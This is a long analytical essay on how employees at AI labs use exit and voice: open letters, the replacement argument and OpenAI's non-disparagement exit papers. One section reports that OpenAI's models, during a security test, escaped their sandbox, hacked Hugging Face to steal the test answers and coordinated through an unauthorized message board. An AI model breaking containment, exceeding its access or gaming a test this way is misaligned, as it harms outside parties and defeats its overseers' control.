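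A safety team could lead people to discount warnings about a lab, much as diversity programs can lead people to discount complaints of discrimination. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser et al., 2013) reports experiments in which participants, mostly from groups that diversity programs don't aim to help, read descriptions of companies with and without such programs. They thought the companies with programs treated minorities and women more fairly, even when they had evidence to the contrary, and took discrimination complaints against those companies less seriously. But the participants were ordinary people reading short descriptions, while a regulator can demand documents and question staff. The experiments also tested formal programs, and the presence of a respected individual might have a larger or smaller effect.

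Reassurance is harmful only if it is false. If a safety team makes a lab safer, people are right to trust the lab somewhat more, and defenders of staying can say that critics count this deserved trust as a harm. But a team's effect on safety is hard to check. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, a post about companies that exaggerate their concern for safety, notes that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. This makes it hard for either critics or the lab to show whether its safety work is mostly for appearance.

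Employees can also alarm the public instead of reassuring it. Carlsmith thinks lab staff are well placed to share credible evidence of danger and to support regulation. If officials acted on warnings like Hubinger's and Marks's, that would be strong evidence against the claim that safety staff mainly provide cover for the lab. But those warnings were mixed. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he feared later systems, which AI itself would help to build.

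### Changing their own judgment

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks a lab will change the employees who expect to change it. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she calls such people deluded and tells them to quit, even though it means giving up money and prestige. Bagiński and Buteau describe a slower process, in which it seems sensible at each point to stay a little longer and ask for a little less, until the employee is doing something far from what they came to do.

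Some people inside the companies recognize that working there could bias their judgment. Nanda finds it hard to keep a very different view from the people around him, and advises others with the same difficulty against joining a less safety-minded lab. Carlsmith expects to work in something of an echo chamber and to hold shares whose value could influence him. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, and to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave or to see the shares lose value. In comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader wanted him to refuse shares so that outsiders could see he had no conflict of interest. The counterargument was that a warning can be more credible when the person giving it stands to lose money.

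Having a stake can quickly affect judgment. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people negotiate a settlement to a lawsuit over a road accident, as plaintiff and defendant. Of the pairs who learned their sides before reading the evidence, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who read the evidence first. Apparently people who already had a side interpreted the same facts in its favor.

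This result supports one of Carlsmith's precautions, publishing his main views on AI before he joined a company. The precaution will help less with what he learns later, because he will already have taken a side. The experiment was short and involved small sums, so it can't show what happens over years of high pay and close friendships. The effect could be much stronger at a lab, or people could notice it and correct for it.

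Moral licensing, in which people feel freer to do something questionable after doing something good, could also impair judgment. Safety researchers might tolerate more from their employer because their own work is admirable. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found a fairly small effect. The effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favored positive results. Most of the studies looked at a single choice made soon after a good deed, so the findings may not apply to choices made over a career.

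Marks's remark about senior employees counts against a simple version of the theory. If pay and company loyalty made people complacent, those with the most of both should worry least. Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But Bagiński and Buteau anticipate this objection. They think some people keep their beliefs but stop acting on them. Coxon similarly complained that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were locked in a race, and he urged researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down.

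Better evidence would come from comparing the limits employees stated before joining with what they later accepted. As Carlsmith points out, a person who changes their mind after joining may have learned something, so a change of view alone wouldn't prove corruption. It would be more suspicious if employees abandoned their earlier limits and couldn't say what new evidence had persuaded them.

### Would someone worse take the job?

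Many employees justify staying by arguing that the lab would replace them with someone who cares less. The argument is strongest when the lab is certain to fill the job, many qualified people want it, and the job involves judgment calls that a careless person would make badly. Someone who decides whether a model has passed a safety test may be in this position. If the likely replacement would be just as careful, staying achieves very little.

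The argument for staying changes when safety skills are scarce. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes a count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who found about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The figure is rough because the companies may define safety work differently. If a lab can't replace a safety engineer who leaves, the work won't get done at all, rather than passing to someone worse. That is a good reason to stay if the lab uses the work.

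For an engineer who makes models more powerful, the same scarcity is a reason to leave. If the lab can't replace them, leaving would slow it down, and they can't argue that someone else would do the work anyway. Employees who say the lab could easily replace them are also admitting that they have little leverage.

The effect of a resignation also depends on where the replacement comes from, which may be a rival lab or a safety nonprofit, and on what the person who resigned does next. Carlsmith makes a related point about Anthropic as a whole. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without it, but he notes that the comparison should include what all its staff would be doing instead.

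The replacement argument can't excuse every job, because almost anyone in a competitive labor market could use it, including people whose work only does harm. It also treats everybody else's choice as fixed, although a lab that could replace any one engineer may be unable to replace a hundred at once. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable acknowledged this under Bagiński and Buteau's post, saying they would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way, but that they didn't believe this was the case. Carlsmith likewise argues that a lab can't end the race by setting an example when some competitors would carry on regardless. That may be true of competitors, but it is less convincing about colleagues, who can talk to one another and agree to act together.

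The argument for staying also doesn't tell anyone when to leave, since it seems to grow stronger as the lab gets worse. Hirschman suspected that people mostly use it to excuse opportunism. Employees can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave and telling someone outside the company. Carlsmith has partly done this, writing that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing in public as much as he wants to. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he doesn't specify what would show that it had come.

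### Whose presence lends the most credibility?

An unknown engineer lends a lab almost no credibility, because hardly anyone outside knows they work there. Critics of the engineer's job should object to the work the engineer does for the lab. But if a public figure known for worrying about AI joins and says nothing, outsiders may assume that someone well informed has examined the lab and approved of it, especially if the job is in safety. Critics have also complained that a donor lent OpenAI credibility by taking a seat on its board, and that the career advisers at 80,000 Hours lend the labs credibility by listing their jobs.

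Carlsmith tried to prevent this inference. He wrote that companies like Anthropic are building a technology with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that none of them has an adequate plan, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also wrote that his choice did signal some approval, because he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would joining some of its competitors. One reader replied that the essay read like a full justification for not working there. Elmore responded on social media with one word, "Sellout." The interviewer in *The moral critic of the AI industry* recalls feeling some understanding for Carlsmith before seeing that response. People who hear that he joined but don't read the essay can't judge how much he endorses.

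It is harder for a lab to reassure people by pointing to open critics such as Hubinger and Marks. But a company that tolerates them can gain a reputation for honesty, and The State of AI argues that talking about extinction has helped Anthropic stand out from its competitors. That reputation is misleading if the candor never affects what the company builds.

Employees can also lose influence by speaking out. Nanda expects that colleagues would either not notice a public statement or resent the trouble it caused, and he thinks internal memos and discussions are more effective. The risk seems to vary between companies. The Anthropic employee who would quit if enough others did regularly tells colleagues that the world's approach to AI is reckless. The employee finds that this does them little harm, but wouldn't expect the same at other labs.

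Bagiński and Buteau want their community to praise people who join a lab and speak out, and to be deeply skeptical of the motives of those who join and stay silent. Silence is weak evidence about motives, since some employees sincerely oppose a ban and others may be arguing hard in private. But a well-known researcher who stays silent for good reasons can lend the lab legitimacy and mislead the public as much as one who stays silent for the money.

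## What have employee open letters achieved?

An employee who speaks out alone may annoy colleagues and is easy to ignore. An open letter spreads the risk among its signatories and shows how many people agree. Four letters by AI lab staff since 2023 stand out for their number of signatories or their demands.

| Letter | Demand | Signatories | Threat | Management's response | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
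| OpenAI staff to the board, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman and resign | 747 of 770 staff, including senior executives | To leave for Microsoft | The board held out for a few days | Altman returned and most directors left |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Four protections for people who raise concerns about AI risk | 13 current and former staff, six of them anonymous | None | OpenAI defended its record | Labs adopted parts of two principles |
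| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse the Pentagon's terms | Hundreds of staff | None | OpenAI signed its own deal | OpenAI tightened its contract; Google signed too |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI development | More than 1,300 staff, including Anthropic's chief executive | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Companies promised the White House they would police themselves |

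### OpenAI's staff against its board

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By Monday Microsoft, the company's main investor, had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI team, and OpenAI's employees were signing a letter against their own board. Tech Monitor counted 505 signatures from about 700 staff. They included Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and was now calling for his own resignation as a director. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

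The signatories wanted the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint new independent directors and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join Altman at Microsoft (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). The threat was believable because they also wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for all OpenAI employees (quoted in DatacenterDynamics).

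In exit-game terms, Microsoft's offer let almost the whole company credibly threaten to leave at once. People who resign usually lose their colleagues and their project, but these employees expected to keep both, along with their chief executive. Their shares gave them little reason to stay. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that OpenAI's commercial prospects under Altman made those shares worth millions of dollars, but they would have been worth far less in a company without staff. Each new signature also made leaving more attractive, because anyone who stayed would have had fewer colleagues.

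It is harder to explain why the board gave in, since its duty was to the nonprofit's mission and it didn't have to preserve the company in all circumstances. According to the letter, directors had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with that mission, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported from an Associated Press copy. A board that believed this could have let everyone leave, but the staff would have gone on building the same technology at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. In the game, an organization that refuses a complaint keeps what it took. OpenAI's directors would have kept only formal control of a company with almost no staff, so refusing was worth very little to them, whether they cared about profit or safety.

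Altman returned to OpenAI after five days. Fortune (2023) credits the threat of mass staff departures with ending the crisis, and notes that Microsoft wasn't the only company trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

Nobody knows how many signatories would have left. Some may have signed because they felt they had to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, said on a podcast in June 2024 that there had been pressure to sign. He agreed that the board should resign but refused to sign because he objected to details of the letter. He also said that OpenAI later asked him about his loyalty and his conduct during the crisis, before dismissing him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. This is only his account, and he had a grievance. But if others felt the same pressure, the 97% is a poor measure of how many employees thought the board was wrong. It is a better measure of the risk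 that employees would leave en masse, since people who signed because of their colleagues might also have followed them out of the company.

The most powerful letter in the group therefore helped to remove directors whose job was to put the mission before profit. The signatories, however, wrote that the board had undermined the mission, and the directors had never publicly explained the dismissal as a dispute over safety. Still, the case shows that employees can use their leverage against the people responsible for preventing drift, as well as against managers who are drifting.

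### A Right to Warn

The following June, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was the only current lab employee to sign by name, and he said he had no particular complaint about his employers. Hinton and two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

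The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories broke no law, and confidentiality agreements stopped staff from discussing them. They asked companies to accept four principles, which VentureBeat printed in full:

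1. The company will not use contracts to forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organization.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

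OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It already had a hotline for anonymous concerns and had promised to soften its departure agreements. The letter can't have prompted that promise, which OpenAI made before the letter, following a report in May by the news site Vox.

Since then, labs have accepted parts of the first two principles. OpenAI said it would not enforce its old non-disparagement terms. Anthropic promised in its 2025 scaling policy not to impose terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and it set up an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy. Both companies' channels are narrower than the second principle, which also calls for anonymous reporting to regulators and an independent body. The third principle is harder to check, because a company's culture can change while its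 rules stay the same.

No lab appears to have accepted the fourth. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

The fourth principle was also the most controversial when the letter appeared. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff reveal confidential information whenever they judged it right. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The signatories had tried to limit the principle by agreeing that people should use an anonymous internal process first. But they also wrote that employees should be free to go public until an adequate process existed, and they thought none did. Achiam's worry fits what safety staff say about their work, since they can't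 get safeguards into a product without help from the people building it.

Platformer complained that the letter and the interviews around it contained very little about what the labs had done wrong. Kokotajlo, who had given up his equity to speak freely, made only one specific allegation in the accompanying *New York Times* article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer conceded that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. If so, the signatories were bound by the kind of agreements they were protesting, and readers couldn't tell whether they were withholding serious evidence or had none.

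The group had almost no leverage. Eight of the 13 had already left their companies, so they had no work to withhold. The four anonymous employees couldn't credibly threaten to quit because OpenAI didn't know who they were.

### We Will Not Be Divided

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to lift limits on military use of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. In February, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences" and refuse as well, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. An early count by The Decoder put the signatories at about 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote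 separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position.

The plan depended on every company holding firm. If one gave way, the Pentagon would get what it wanted and the others would only lose business. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI maintained that it had obtained the same restrictions in a different way (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). The government blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk".

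Within days, Altman conceded in a post that the rushed agreement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’*, 2026). OpenAI went back to the Pentagon to add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026). Under the new wording, nobody may "intentionally" use OpenAI's systems to spy on Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency cannot use them without a further contract change.

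Staff may have contributed to this change, but they weren't the only source of pressure. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI amends Pentagon deal after backlash over surveillance concerns* (2026) describes a wider public backlash, with more people uninstalling ChatGPT. A company with hundreds of millions of users had good reason to reassure them whatever its employees thought. The amendment also addressed only the surveillance half of the letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* treats autonomous kill chains, in which AI systems find and attack targets without a human decision, as the central issue in Anthropic's dispute. The nonprofit reads OpenAI's contract as permitting them. If that reading is right, the employees gained something on surveillance but lost on weapons.

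In March some Google and OpenAI employees signed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic's legal fight with the government. Google staff appealed to their own management again on April 27, when organizers released a letter in which hundreds of AI researchers urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, as reported in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed an agreement for such work at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

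More than 560 employees had signed by then. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose", without the restrictions Anthropic had insisted on. Google defended the deal in a statement to the Washington Examiner, saying it was proud to join a broad group of leading AI labs supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

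Google's employees had done much better in 2018. Nolan (2026) recalls their campaign against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Staff signed an open letter, management resisted, several people resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. One difference is that some employees left in 2018. Another is that by April 2026 OpenAI and xAI already had agreements for classified work, so a refusal by Google would have cost it business without preventing the Pentagon from getting AI. The political climate had also changed, and Google had just seen what the government did to Anthropic. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most.

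### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected this environment to outside code libraries. They then inferred that the test answers might be stored at Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. They broke into its systems and took the answers.

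OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, but nobody had asked the models to attack another company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, according to The Record. Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI and described a multi-day attack in which AI agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

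The incident was a real case, inside a lab, of what had been an abstract worry. According to a *New York Times* article carried by *The Irish Times*, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly.

### Pacing the Frontier

One week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argued that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

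The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible later, such as ways for each company to verify that its rivals had slowed down too. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that some experts compare this to nuclear arms control. The break-in made the request urgent, but Anthropic had already written in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

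The petition grew from 1,134 to 1,224 signatories in about a day, and later passed 1,300. Signatories included Dario Amodei and several of his cofounders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Anthropic supported the petition as a company. OpenAI also said that the world might one day need to pace AI progress, and offered to help develop the means to do so. Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

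Even so, most employees didn't sign. On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% overall (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Those who hadn't signed may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or not seen the letter. The low share at Anthropic suggests that the chief executive's signature put little pressure on everyone else.

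The letter's wording attracted signatories who want quite different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a comment published with it, described a "deadly race" that humanity had to slow down to survive. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Soares thought the text was too soft. He complained, in remarks that thezvi reproduces, that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity, and that the signatories had used the phrase to hide their real fear. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have had fewer and less senior signatories.

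### Is it still voice if the boss signs?

*Pacing the Frontier* addressed the US government and asked for something that several lab leaders had already supported, so it was hardly voice against the labs in Hirschman's sense. The companies could endorse it and give up almost nothing, since it obliged them to do nothing unless the government acted. It also let them appear cautious while they continued to race.

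But for signatories who object to the race as a whole, the government was the right target, and executives' support made the request more persuasive. A senator might dismiss a few hundred worried engineers as a minority, but less easily if their chief scientist agrees with them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly so that people across the industry would know they agreed with each other. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which goes further than the letter.

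Employees can also use an endorsement later, if the company acts against it. Anthropic soon provided an example by privately circulating a draft federal law that, according to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, would have made it extremely hard for anyone to stop dangerous AI development. The federal government could have halted a model's training only if the commerce secretary persuaded one court of an imminent risk, and the order would have expired after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin finds the draft hard to reconcile with the company's stated fears, though he accepts that Anthropic had reason to distrust the Trump administration with wider powers. He urged Anthropic's staff to object. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite part of the draft.

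People who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* alongside Amodei could point out that a government can't control the pace of AI development without a working way to slow it down. The letter didn't give them the power to make Anthropic change the bill, but it made the bill's inconsistency with what Amodei had signed easier to explain to outsiders.

The US government has not yet done what the signatories asked. In September several chief executives called for a slowdown themselves, and the White House then held talks with the largest companies. After the talks, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised in a document to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. The promise is voluntary and covers only American companies, so it falls far short of an international system for checking what every developer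 is doing.

### From signatures to organization

A letter gives employees no way to ensure that a company keeps its word. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff exists partly to address this problem. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Irish Times, it aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage there.

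The coalition supports interested employees and is looking into ways to organize them. Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, arguing that AI companies struggle to make credible promises because nobody inside can enforce them. Organized staff could demand that a company hire independent evaluators by a fixed date, or that it disclose how it divides its computing power, which might have settled the argument over OpenAI's 20% pledge.

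US labor law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. Alexander thinks this covers many safety issues, such as whistleblower protection and the staffing of safety teams. Workers who strike over a danger to the public would lose that protection, but he doubts a company would dismiss dozens of researchers it could hardly replace.

He also suggests that staff at different labs could make agreements with each other. Suppose OpenAI wanted to build a type of model that was harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise build it first. Employees at both companies could agree to refuse, so neither company would have to fear that the other would build it. *We Will Not Be Divided* failed because there was no such agreement. Alexander admits that such an agreement might be on the edge of what the law allows, and that Meta or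 a Chinese lab could still build the model.

His argument depends on how many employees would really strike, and which ones. Anthropic's employees gave up very little by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, and about one in ten did so at first. The most willing strikers may be safety researchers, whose absence wouldn't stop a company from building stronger models. Organizers also need employees to talk openly with each other, but the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Alexander thinks employees should hurry anyway, because AI could begin to replace them as soon as 2027, and they would lose their leverage along with their jobs.

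### What made a letter change a decision

Of the four letters, only the one from November 2023 clearly reversed a decision. *Pacing the Frontier* had far more signatories, so the number of names matters less than the share of the workforce that signed and what they were prepared to do. OpenAI's board risked losing almost everyone who could do the work, and those people had somewhere else to work, while the other three groups made no threats.

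It also helped that the board could meet the demand immediately and on its own, and that everyone would see whether it had. Google and OpenAI could have refused the Pentagon too, but each would have faced consequences that the other might avoid. The US government can't build an international system alone. But an easily met demand isn't enough. Any lab could have quickly adopted all four principles of *A Right to Warn*, but the signatories had no way to make one do so.

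Money may be the most important difference. In 2023 the employees, their chief executive and the company's largest investor all stood to gain from the same outcome. When employees ask for more safety, they usually ask the company to give up revenue or speed, which would often reduce the value of their own shares. No lab has yet faced a credible threat by most of its staff to leave over safety. The 2023 letter shows that such a threat could work, but it is weak evidence of whether enough employees would join one.

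Employees can also press a company collectively without a public letter, and other methods may work better. In May 2026 OpenAI employees confronted the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about its links to Leading the Future, a political group that opposed state AI laws and had received $25 million from Brockman and his wife. On June 1 OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability had also disappointed staff. In the same period, the company dropped that support and endorsed a stronger safety bill.

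The timing suggests that the employees had some influence, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. Transformer also found that the statement left out Lehane's part in setting up the group, so the company may have done more to reassure its staff than to change its conduct. Wiblin believes that objections like these work because labs worry that employees will decide their employer is the bad guy and leave. If he is right, employees can have leverage without threatening in writing to leave, as long as management thinks some of them might.

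## How do contracts, equity and the risk of dismissal limit what employees say?

Staff can put this kind of pressure on a lab only if they feel free to say what worries them. They may keep quiet because of a contract, because much of their wealth is in the company's shares, or because they fear losing their jobs. Outsiders may then take their silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

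Many technology companies ask employees to sign confidentiality agreements, which protect secrets. Non-disparagement agreements go further and can forbid even true criticism based only on public information. Until May 2024, OpenAI obtained non-disparagement agreements from departing staff.

New employees at OpenAI signed papers that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel their vested equity, which for many was worth more than their salary. Few people gave this requirement much thought, because a general release is normally just a promise not to sue.

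The second step came when they left and saw the release, which included a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post co-written by Adam Scholl, quotes the main clauses. People who signed had to keep the terms "completely confidential" and were liable for all damage a breach might cause the company. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed the papers in Vox, reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, she added that people who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned.

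In two cases that Piper reviewed, people had seven days to sign instead of 60, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee consulted a lawyer anyway and refused to sign. OpenAI then changed its approach and told him that he might be unable to sell his equity, according to Piper's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only at occasional sales that the company arranges. OpenAI could therefore make someone's equity almost worthless to them by excluding them from those sales, and still truthfully say that it had taken nothing back.

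OpenAI's non-disparagement terms date from at least 2017, but the threat to equity began only in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm. In a comment on the LessWrong post, a person who left in 2017 recalled having no equity to lose.

In the exit game, a researcher who would lose valuable shares by leaving cannot credibly threaten to leave. OpenAI's exit papers instead let employees leave and keep their shares, as long as they said nothing critical afterward. The company would still lose a valued researcher's work, but it had less reason to fear what the researcher might tell the public.

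### How the terms became public

Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation from OpenAI in April 2024. On May 11 he confirmed on LessWrong that he had refused to sign the agreement, and that the equity at risk was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. If those figures are right, he was prepared to leave his family with $300,000 to $350,000. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticize the company, though he wasn't sure yet what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

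Like Kokotajlo, Evan Hubinger and a few other former employees were free of the non-disparagement terms, because they had either not signed them or never been asked to. But most people had apparently signed and so could not mention the agreement, which is why a single public refusal revealed so much.

Piper published her first article on May 17. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and Altman responded publicly the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

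Piper then obtained documents that made this hard to believe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days to keep vested units. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers allowed OpenAI to cancel the equity of people who didn't sign a release, to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and to decide who could take part in share sales.

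Altman may have signed long legal papers without reading them closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. Todor Markov, a former employee, declared in a 2025 court filing that Altman had directly lied to staff about his knowledge of the practice and his part in it (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, and the filing supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kwon, by contrast, admitted that his team had noticed the provision about a month before the story broke.

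On May 23, six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. In the same memo, OpenAI also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The company promised to remove those terms from its standard exit papers. Under the memo, Kokotajlo would keep the equity he had expected to lose.

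OpenAI conceded much faster here than labs usually do in response to open letters. The terms were embarrassing and hard to defend, and the company gave up very little by dropping them. Many current employees were also angry, and they had a personal stake because they would all have to sign the same papers one day.

### What the memo left unresolved

OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Scholl and his co-author estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but they found only five who had publicly reported their release.

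That count probably understates how many people OpenAI released, because the secrecy clause could remain in force after OpenAI canceled the non-disparagement term. The person who left in 2017 received an email canceling that term, then realized they still weren't allowed to reveal that it had existed. They asked OpenAI for permission and got it, but others may not have thought to ask. OpenAI sent people who left later a different email, which said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all.

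It was also unclear whether these emails were legally binding. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. An email about what a company "intends" also leaves it room to change its mind. OpenAI told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell their shares at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change, but it didn't promise not to exclude its critics from share sales.

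OpenAI's confidentiality agreements also remained in force. Barnes thought these did more to prevent criticism than the non-disparagement terms, because they covered anything an employee had observed inside the company. Someone without a non-disparagement agreement could say that OpenAI was moving too fast, but might not be able to describe a failed test that had convinced them.

Finally, the memo applied only to OpenAI. AIWI notes, citing the legal publication Lawfare, that the law had not changed to stop other labs from asking for the same terms.

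### Anthropic's severance agreements

In the summer of 2024, a LessWrong user citing private information made a similar allegation about Anthropic. The user said the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it and never to reveal the promise. The user knew of no threat to vested equity but thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

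Some employees replied that they had never seen such terms, and one had just reread his contract and found none. Another user answered that this proved little, because people still working at OpenAI hadn't known what its exit papers would contain either. A person who had left Anthropic in June 2023 gave more useful evidence, saying the company had never offered them such an agreement.

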